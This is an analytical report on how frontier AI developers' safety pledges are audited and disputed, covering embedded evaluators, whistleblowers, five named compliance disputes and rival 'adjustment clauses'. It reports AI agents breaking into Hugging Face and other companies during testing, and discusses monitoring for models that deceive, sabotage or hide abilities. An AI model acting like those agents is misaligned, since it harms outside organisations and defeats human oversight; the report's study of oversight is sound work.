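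In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

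The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports him. Three researchers from METR and Redwood had six days on site. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning. OpenAI had also limited the investigation to the week of the attack.

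METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, explains that OpenAI originally planned to give the researchers two days but invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. They still produced what The Indian Express called the most comprehensive account of the incident so far. A small team can therefore discover that a control failed, but it has much more trouble establishing that the controls work everywhere. For that reason, a report of a problem from such a team deserves more weight than a report that finds none.

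An evaluator may also go easy on a developer that pays it. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models. It reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it doesn't need developers' money. Apollo Research's published norms bar anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Goodfire is a harder case because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but the report suggests how close an assessor's commercial ties to its host can become.

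Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access, which the developer can decline to renew, so an evaluator that wants to return has a reason to be tactful. Publication rights like METR's at Anthropic help because they let an evaluator complain publicly about its treatment, but they don't oblige the company to invite it back.

Developers worry most that evaluators' staff could carry trade secrets to rivals. Such staff do hold information that others might want to steal. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one of them the theft of a key to public models, though it believes that no sensitive information was accessed. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that evaluators also need to protect their unpublished test questions, and call protecting both sides' secrets "mutual privacy". A developer that saw the questions could train its model on them,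 and a good score would then mean little.

Redaction is the usual compromise, but a person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information a company regards as vital intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The two sides then argue about the passage readers most need. METR's right to criticise redactions gives Anthropic a reason not to overuse them. The evaluator can also say how much the missing material matters, as METR did in its February to March report.

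Critics also complain that OpenAI gave its assessors less than the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI answered that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. No accepted standard exists, but OpenAI could have worked from METR's October proposal, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about access limits and redactions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

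The same gap affects the external auditors that the Accord requires. The Accord sets no qualifications for them, and no body independent of the companies certifies that they are competent and free of conflicts. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord. Another signatory could make the same claim after hiring a consultancy to read its policies for a week. Until there is a common standard, readers have to look at each auditor's access and terms before deciding how much to trust its approval.

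### What employees can report

Employees know things that no evaluator would think to ask about. In 2024 Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, claimed that the company had not kept its pledge to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety. Outsiders would have struggled to detect such a breach, since a company's products don't reveal how it allocates computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, later reaffirmed the pledge, but his statement does not show whether the company had kept it.

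Contracts can keep such people quiet through non-disparagement clauses, which forbid departing employees to criticise the company. According to Altman, OpenAI in May 2024 removed terms that had required employees to stay silent and had let the company revoke stock options it had already granted. Under terms like these, a former employee who spoke about a broken promise could lose a lot of money.

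Whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate against employees who make protected disclosures, which are mostly reports of illegal conduct. Breaking a voluntary commitment is not in itself illegal, so an employee who reports a breach may have no protection. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter complaining of a lack of whistleblower protections. They wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

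OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it is to judge these cases from outside. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang say OpenAI fired them on pretexts. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, and the group wrote in its letter that he took care to remove sensitive details, according to Associated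 Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI denies that it fired the three safety researchers for raising safety concerns. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the company as saying that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI did not describe the violations, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Their belief reflects OpenAI's reputation but isn't evidence about what happened, and nobody outside the company has seen the investigation.

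Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the firings to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, so that fear has not come true. The three also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, which is harder to measure. An employee who has seen a colleague fired, whatever the real reason, may say less to the next evaluator. Anthropic's rule that staff may speak to METR as they would to a colleague reduces this risk by telling them in advance what they may share. OpenAI's list of approved contacts also gives clear permission, but to fewer people.

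Resignations are easier to observe than leaks but usually reveal less. An Anthropic researcher who quit after the Hugging Face break-in gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading. Such warnings about the whole industry can be sincere and well informed, but they need not identify a promise that Anthropic broke.

### What a rival learns

A developer deciding whether to keep its commitments would want to know whether its competitors are keeping theirs, but none of these arrangements gives it a right to find out. Evaluators report to the host, the public or both, and competitors read the same redacted text as the public. After the summer pilot, OpenAI had 61 pages on the state of its monitoring, while Anthropic could read a summary published ten weeks after the work ended. That summary described a system that OpenAI had already been expanding during the test.

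METR has worked inside both companies, so its staff may know more about how the two compare than either company does. They can't share that knowledge, because neither company would let in an evaluator that briefed its competitor. Apollo's post *We need 3rd party training run assessments* suggests a way around this, where an independent party reviews the sensitive material and reports only its conclusion to the public, policymakers or other developers. The rival would have to trust the evaluator's judgement without seeing the evidence, which is easier if the evaluator had broad access and could publish freely.

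A rival also has to interpret what the evaluator leaves out. If Apollo's report doesn't mention a promised safeguard, the safeguard may have been outside the four claims, OpenAI may have had the passage redacted, or Apollo may have checked and found nothing wrong. A declined attestation is stronger evidence of a breach, but OpenAI might decline because the employee was mistaken. A rival that treated the refusal as proof could be wrong, and it has no right to question the evaluator or OpenAI to find out.

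## Who rules on an alleged breach, and how disputed cases ended

Six kinds of body could rule on an alleged breach: the developer itself, the convener, the other signatories, auditors, watchdogs and the press, and courts or regulators. To settle a dispute, a body must see the evidence, have the authority to interpret the commitment, be independent of the company it is judging, and issue a decision that someone is obliged to follow.

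### Who could rule

| Body | Can it see the evidence? | May it interpret the promise? | Is it independent? | Must anyone obey it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer and its board committee | Yes, nearly all of it | Yes | No, although outside directors have some distance from managers | The company's own staff |
| The convener | Mostly what companies choose to share | Informally | Of the companies, but it has a political stake | No |
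| Fellow signatories | Little beyond the public record | Each for itself | No, they compete with the accused | No |
| Auditors and embedded evaluators | Much of it, within an agreed scope | Only the claims they agreed to check | Partly, since the developer chooses them | No |
| Watchdogs and the press | Public evidence and leaks | They can argue for a reading | Usually of the company, though many campaign on AI | No |
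| Courts and regulators | Yes, though a company may resist | Only where a law makes the promise relevant | Yes | Yes |

Developers routinely interpret their own commitments and sometimes announce their conclusions. In October 2023, OpenAI said it had met its White House commitment to join a forum for shared safety standards by co-founding the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft (OpenAI, 2023). This claim was reasonable and easy to judge, since anyone could check that the forum existed. But OpenAI itself decided that a new body founded entirely by companies that had made the same commitment was enough to satisfy it.

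A board committee is slightly more independent of the managers. OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee with the power to delay releases until they met safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. OpenAI's staff have to obey the committee's decisions. However, the committee decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and a company can release a safe model while breaking a promise about how it would test it. The committees under the Accord do review compliance with the Accord, but their members are directors of the company under review, and none of the Accord's four layers requires them to publish their conclusions.

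The convener helped to write the promise, so its interpretation carries weight. The White House used that position in December 2026 to add dates to the Accord, but it announced no procedure for ruling on whether a company had met them. The British and South Korean governments were the conveners at Seoul. Britain has its own testers at the AI Security Institute, but Rost points out that the institute can't block a release or compel a developer to disclose anything. If a developer declines to hand over a model before launch, no one is required to tell Parliament. Conveners also have a reason to avoid finding a breach, because that would embarrass the government that announced the pledge.

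Fellow signatories have the expertise to follow the evidence, but they also gain customers if the accused company loses them. Two signatories, OpenAI and Microsoft, once had a formal say over each other's releases through a joint Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI described in the same 2023 update. The board had to approve either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold, and GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. The two companies were commercial partners, though, and the board did not judge whether either had kept its public promises. Signatories that are only competitors have no such arrangement under the Accord.

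Auditors and embedded evaluators get closer to the evidence than any other outsiders, but a developer can control what they publish. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about it. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account. METR's later terms at Anthropic are much better. Even with full freedom to publish, an evaluator mostly establishes facts, such as whether a monitor missed an attack. Someone with the authority to rule must still decide whether those facts amount to a breach.

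Nuclear inspection separates verifying facts from ruling on breaches. As Rost describes it, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency verify what a state has done with its nuclear material, then report to the agency's Board of Governors, which can refer the state to the United Nations Security Council. This process can be very slow. The board found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the underlying violations. Under the Accord, an auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and there is no provision for the report to go to anyone else.

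Watchdogs and reporters can say what they think a promise means, but they can't demand documents. Companies often reply because they care about the coverage. Accusing a large company also carries risks. The Decoder reported that OpenAI served subpoenas on supporters of California's AI law SB 53, including people from the advocacy group Encode and The Midas Project. The recipients said that OpenAI wanted private communications about the law and details of their funders, and they saw this as intimidation. OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its existing case against Elon Musk and were meant to preserve evidence. Whichever account is right, a small organisation still has to deal with a subpoena. Watchdogs also aren't neutral. Encode and The Midas Project press AI companies to be more careful, so readers have reason to want their conclusions checked by someone else.

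Of the possible judges, courts and regulators are the most independent and the most likely to be obeyed. But they can rule only on breaches of law, so an accuser has to find a law that breaking the promise also violated.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The suit alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, the office says, OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta's office also says that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight.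 KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and promised to keep working constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

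The case also shows how slowly even a state obtains evidence. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. In his complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, he says OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If the case reaches judgment, the court will decide whether OpenAI broke California law, not whether it breached the Accord, which the company signed two months after the attack.

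### Breach, reinterpretation and revision

Companies accused of breaking a promise rarely admit it. They are more likely to say that the promise meant something narrower than the accuser claims, or that they had already changed it.

A developer's framework might require it to publish test results with every release. If it releases a model without publishing any, it has breached the framework. If it argues that a trial version isn't a release, it is reinterpreting the promise by narrowing what the same words cover. If it changes the rule to "every major release" before putting out the trial version, it has revised the promise and complies with the new one.

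An amendment doesn't excuse a breach that happened before it took effect, so conduct should be judged against the text in force at the time. A company's interpretation of its commitment is more convincing if the company published it long before the dispute. Some reinterpretations are legitimate, because many of these promises are ambiguous. A company can't cancel a promise it made jointly with others by rewriting its own framework.

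### Google and the Gemini 2.5 Pro documentation

Google had promised in the 2023 White House commitments to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations it had carried out. At Seoul in 2024, it agreed to be publicly transparent about how it was implementing its safety promises, except for information that would increase risk or was commercially sensitive. The Seoul signatories also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. Neither text set a number of days for publication.

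On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card (Google's name for a document similar to a system card). Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In mid-April it published a short card that critics said gave too little detail on safety testing.

The campaign group PauseAI treated this as a broken promise. That June its supporters held a mock trial, with a judge and jury, outside Google DeepMind's London office. In August 2025 sixty UK parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous safety checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

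Nobody with authority ruled on the alleged breach. The letter's signatories sat in Parliament but signed as individuals, and Parliament made no finding. The British government had co-convened the Seoul summit, and its institute had some knowledge of the testing, but the government issued no public ruling. Google kept the model on the market. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a separate report assessing the model against the company's safety framework. This was an improvement, though nobody has shown that the letter caused it.

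Google's defence mostly reinterpreted the promise, since it depended on the word "experimental". This argument is weak when the public can already use the model, because the risks come from use, whatever the model is called. If the argument were accepted, a developer could avoid reporting indefinitely by calling each new model an experiment. Google's case is stronger on timing, because the promise set no deadline. A three-week delay clearly goes against the purpose of the promise, but it is harder to say which words the delay breaks. A neutral adjudicator could have decided what counts as a release and how soon a report is due, which would have helped every other signatory.

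### xAI's missed deadline

The next dispute concerned a promise by the Seoul signatories, including xAI, to publish safety frameworks by the AI summit in Paris, which opened on 10 February 2025. That day, xAI posted a document of about eight pages, marked as a draft, that applied to future models it was not yet developing. The company wrote that it planned to release a revised version within three months.

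No revised version had appeared by 10 May. The Midas Project, which was tracking the Seoul promises, pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline too. xAI offered no public explanation at the time. It published a finished framework on 20 August 2025, more than six months after the Paris summit.

xAI could have made two arguments. It could have said that the February draft satisfied the Seoul promise, which did not forbid drafts. It could also have said that it had only "planned" to revise the draft by May, much as the Accord's signatories "will aim" to have their board committees meet. The second argument has something to it. The first does not have much, because the promise was to explain how a company would manage severe risks from its frontier models, and a draft that left out every model xAI was then building could hardly do that.

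This was a breach, and the clearest of the five, since anyone could confirm it by checking the dates against the draft. Still, no convener declared xAI in breach, and there was no agreed penalty to apply. The matter ended when xAI published the document. The company later joined the other five signatories of the Accord, with new deadlines.

### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns a level to a model's dangerous capabilities and prescribes safeguards for each level. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but was activating the associated safeguards.

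The framework's safeguards include protection against a High-risk model that itself goes wrong, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these measures in place before release.

OpenAI had applied other safeguards. Its *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and using automated monitors that redirect high-risk traffic to a less capable model. These measures are aimed at hackers who want the model's help, and would do less about a model that misbehaves without anyone asking it to, which was the danger The Midas Project had raised.

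OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It argued that the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had included a clarifying statement in the model's safety report. It said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws".

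The two sides dispute whether the framework contained the autonomy condition and whether the model lacked autonomy. On the first question, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous. OpenAI knows what it meant when it wrote the framework, but outsiders could rely only on the wording, which OpenAI itself accepts was unclear. On the second, OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for autonomy and uses substitutes. The Midas Project noted that a less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

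The timing does not fully favour either side. OpenAI published its reading, including the autonomy condition, before The Midas Project complained, so it was not a response to the accusation. But OpenAI published this clarification only when it released the model, so an outsider who had read the framework the day before would not have known about it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI also deserves some credit for choosing the High label without proof that the model warranted it. If cautious labels expose companies to more accusations, other companies may wait for proof before applying them.

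This was the only one of the five disputes with a possible official adjudicator from the start. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so California's attorney general could bring a case. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No regulator or court has publicly ruled on the allegation since. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of developers.

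The argument about the framework continued with later models. After the Hugging Face attack in July, Johnston and Calvin told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the model involved had reached Critical, the framework's highest level. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed that, and whether it planned to have Critical safeguards in place before going further. It was up to OpenAI to decide whether a model was Critical, and it first applied that label in September, to GPT-6 Astra.

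The Midas Project then made a new accusation based on a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May 2026. Under this framework, OpenAI would rate each new model from one to three in four risk categories: cyberattacks, weapons such as chemical and biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), the group found no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which remained the basis of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit regulatory requirements.

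That answer would be stronger if the two documents covered the same risks. The Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the risk that the summer's incidents had made most pressing. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also has two documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework written for SB 53 and its older safety policy, and sees one as written for the law and the other "for real". A company with two documents can cite one when accused of breaking the other, though each may serve a legitimate purpose.

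### Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Anthropic openly dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would now consider its competitors' position when deciding whether to delay, and would not necessarily stop if it lacked a significant lead.

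Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning its most important safety pledge. The Future of Life Institute later counted the change among the weakened pause commitments in its index. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, it would lose its influence and the world could end up less safe. The new policy also separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

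Anthropic's own leadership decided the matter. Under the previous version of the policy, the board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. The change was therefore a revision made through a procedure Anthropic had already published. To call it a breach of the old policy, a critic would need evidence that, before the change took effect, Anthropic reached the point where it should have paused but carried on, and no public evidence establishes that.

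But the critics' complaint does not depend on a breach. People valued the original pledge because it would bind Anthropic when stopping was expensive. A pledge that the company can withdraw as stopping becomes expensive gives them much less assurance, even if the company withdraws it honestly and explains why. Rost makes a similar point about an earlier revision, in May 2025, which outside observers also saw as a weakening. No external body could object to it, demand a justification or impose consequences. Anthropic's Seoul promise to stop remained in place, though the company sets the thresholds for that promise too.

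Amodei has since made a looser promise. In the second part of his essay on pacing AI development, he promised to stop if Anthropic could no longer build the technology safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to recognise that moment, or why he would actually stop when it came. The promise has the same weakness as the old one, because Anthropic would judge for itself whether it could still build the technology safely.

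### OpenAI and employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Altman matched Anthropic's pledge and said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. He gave no date for this and did not define the phrase. On 16 November OpenAI announced its agreements with the four assessors.

Many safety researchers responded that this wasn't what Altman had promised. The assessors had narrow assignments and could not read the company's internal chat. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, speaking to NPR, the US public radio network, mocked the idea of an "employee" who may discuss company information only with "whitelisted coworkers". Mother Jones added that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, or set such different terms for each assessor.

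OpenAI defended the quality of the access but did not claim that it matched an employee's. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use", which it had chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. OpenAI presented the agreements as a start by titling its announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

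There is a fair argument for OpenAI here. Few employees of a large company can see everything, and someone who works on one training run may know little about the next. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will set its own priorities within the run it is examining. An employee with a single project might have about as much freedom.

However, an employee with a question can normally ask a colleague without first involving the company. METR's October proposal sensibly defined the phrase as the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that a developer can come close to this while protecting customer data and model designs. By METR's definition, OpenAI's first phase falls short of what Altman described.

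It is less clear whether this is already a breach, because Altman's pledge had no deadline and OpenAI may widen the access later. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has not met the pledge, although he welcomes the assessments and rates the four organisations highly. He also noticed that OpenAI tied the programme to the Accord and did not mention the pledge. The Accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI could plausibly satisfy it with much less than employee-like access. OpenAI appears to be starting to reinterpret its commitment by measuring its conduct against the weaker of the two promises, but it has not said that the September pledge no longer applies.

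No one has ruled on whether the programme as a whole breaks Altman's promise, and a member of the public who thinks it does has nowhere to complain. The protocols in OpenAI's announcement include one on oversight and dispute resolution, but they are rules for running the assessments. Altman made the pledge on his own, so there is no convener, and Anthropic has no right to enforce it. Two weeks after the announcement, the terms OpenAI had chosen were still in place.

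### Who had the last word

| Dispute | What the company did | Who had the last word | Neutral finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reinterpreted which releases count; an arguable breach | Google | None |
| xAI, safety framework | Breached a deadline | xAI, by publishing late | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Either a breach or a reinterpretation | OpenAI, so far | None; the attorney general's office would not comment |
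| Anthropic, pause pledge | Revised its policy | Anthropic | None |
| OpenAI, evaluator access | Fell short of the pledge so far, with no deadline to break | OpenAI, so far | None |

In all five disputes, the accused company has so far had the last word, and nobody independent of both sides has made a finding. The cases show what happens after an accusation: a watchdog or campaign group makes it, a reporter asks the company for a reply, the company gives its own interpretation, and the exchange stops there. Five well-known cases can't establish how often developers keep their promises, because kept promises don't lead to public disputes.

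The lack of an adjudicator mattered least in xAI's case, where everyone could see that the document was late, and most in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Resolving that dispute required someone to read the framework's history, examine OpenAI's tests for autonomy and decide what the ambiguous wording required. Only OpenAI's employees had seen those tests, so its critics were arguing without them.

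The lack of a ruling also hurts a company that did nothing wrong. If OpenAI read its framework correctly, it still has no ruling to confirm that, and The Midas Project can repeat the accusation whenever OpenAI releases a new model. OpenAI's competitors have to decide how to respond without knowing whether it followed its rules.

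## How rival developers respond to a suspected breach

A developer that suspects a rival of a breach can't take the case to a common adjudicator, but it can ask the rival for an explanation, criticise it publicly or complain to the government. It can refuse the rival technical help or access to its models. It can also change its own safeguards, either lowering them to the rival's level or raising them and inviting others to follow. Or it can ignore the suspected breach and leave its own safeguards unchanged.

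### Asking, accusing and carrying on

Companies don't publish their private enquiries to each other, so outsiders can't tell how often they ask or what answers they get. OpenAI doesn't seem to learn enough this way. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, it complained of making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". OpenAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and shares an evaluator, METR, with Anthropic. If a company with those connections doesn't know, a smaller developer probably doesn't either.

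A rival also has good reasons not to answer fully. An admission could be used against it in a lawsuit, and details of safeguards can reveal how a company trains its models. Competition law may make both sides more cautious, although Altman said in September that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to start reassuring the public, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

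Publicly criticising a rival is risky for a company with similar problems, and in 2026 most of the leading developers had them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and on 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organisations. In August Meta's Muse turned out to have hacked another company, and in September Google said that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. If any of the four had accused another of weak controls, the accused company could have pointed to the accuser's own incidents.

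Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it had found the three intrusions by reviewing 141,000 of its own evaluation runs, which was more useful than accusing OpenAI. The timing suggests that OpenAI's incident prompted the review, though KTVU's report doesn't establish this. Google disclosed its intrusions later, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

The remaining quiet option is to keep one's own standard whatever the rival does, which can put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A competitor that skipped such monitoring could use that computing power for its next model. OpenAI also said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September came at "a real competitive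 cost".

Rivals that hear about this kind of pause afterwards, and can't check it, have little reason to count on the next one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns that summer were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

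### Permission to match a rival downwards

A developer that wants to lower its safeguards because a rival has lower ones may already have given itself permission in an adjustment clause. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The trigger is another frontier developer's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If that happens, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but OpenAI set four conditions when it announced the clause:

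1. It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves such decisions to the company under its general procedure for safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. None of the four conditions requires OpenAI to hear the rival's side or ask an outsider to check its conclusion.

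Under the framework requirements that OpenAI might loosen, a model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, for instance against helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

Suppose a rival releases a model with dangerous biological knowledge. OpenAI buys access, asks questions that its own model would refuse, and gets answers. The rival may still be screening its customers or watching accounts for suspicious patterns, which a short test would not reveal. In that case, OpenAI would be reacting to a false alarm if it loosened its safeguards. A third developer with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's change to justify lowering its own. The fourth condition limits the damage by requiring OpenAI's safeguards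 to stay stronger than the rival's, but they could be only slightly stronger.

Anthropic's current policy has a different trigger. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that the company's promise to delay dangerous AI lapses once the company stops believing that it has "a significant lead". That lead depends on how capable rivals' models are, so a competitor could release Anthropic from the promise by catching up, even if it kept all its own commitments. Anthropic has to judge only its own lead, which is easier than judging a rival's safeguards, but outsiders then have to check what the company believes rather than whether an event occurred.

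Google DeepMind's position is less clear. In the Future of Life Institute's July index, reviewers thought the company had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. According to Semafor, its chief executive has expressed concerns like Amodei's, and both have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

OpenAI's clause may not last in its present form. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that by August the company was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed thresholds that partly dated from 2023. In September, Altman said such frameworks had served their purpose but focused on releasing finished models, and that the industry now had to address how it develops them. He didn't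 say what would happen to the clause.

The law also limits how far the clause can reach. California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which bars the company from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Loosening the Preparedness Framework wouldn't by itself loosen this one, though OpenAI wrote both and can revise them.

### Whether the clauses are defensible

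The main argument for adjustment clauses is that a careful developer loses influence if it stops alone. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its pause pledge. One of its executives told TIME, as Semafor reports, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". It is also more honest for a company to adopt a clause that requires it to announce the change than to make an unconditional promise and quietly break it under pressure.

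OpenAI's third condition adds an argument about marginal risk, the extra danger one more system creates when a similar one is already available. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from a rival's model, refusing to give the same instructions protects few people. This is a reasonable argument about misuse, provided the second model is no more capable or widely used than the first. It is much weaker for models that misbehave on their own. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm didn't depend on whether another company's agents were also badly contained, and a second developer with weak containment adds a second source of accidents.

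Critics usually object that the company judging whether a rival has behaved badly enough profits from deciding that it has. The company often can't see the rival's internal safeguards, and nobody can overrule its decision. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's adjustment clause drew criticism as soon as it was published. Altman's later statement that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" makes the clause harder to invoke without embarrassment, though it doesn't strictly contradict it, since OpenAI would say that an adjustment meeting the clause's four conditions isn't reckless.

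The objection is stronger against Anthropic's wording than against OpenAI's. OpenAI has at least named an event that others could dispute and promised to announce its response. Anthropic's wording refers to a "significant lead", which may not involve any single event to dispute, and rivals that disagree about who is ahead can each sincerely believe they are behind.

### Raising the standard and inviting others

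Amodei thinks competition can also raise safety standards, and calls this the "Race to the Top". In his example, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a candidate joins partly because of it. Amodei then asks the new recruit to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He has seen similar effects with customers and the media.

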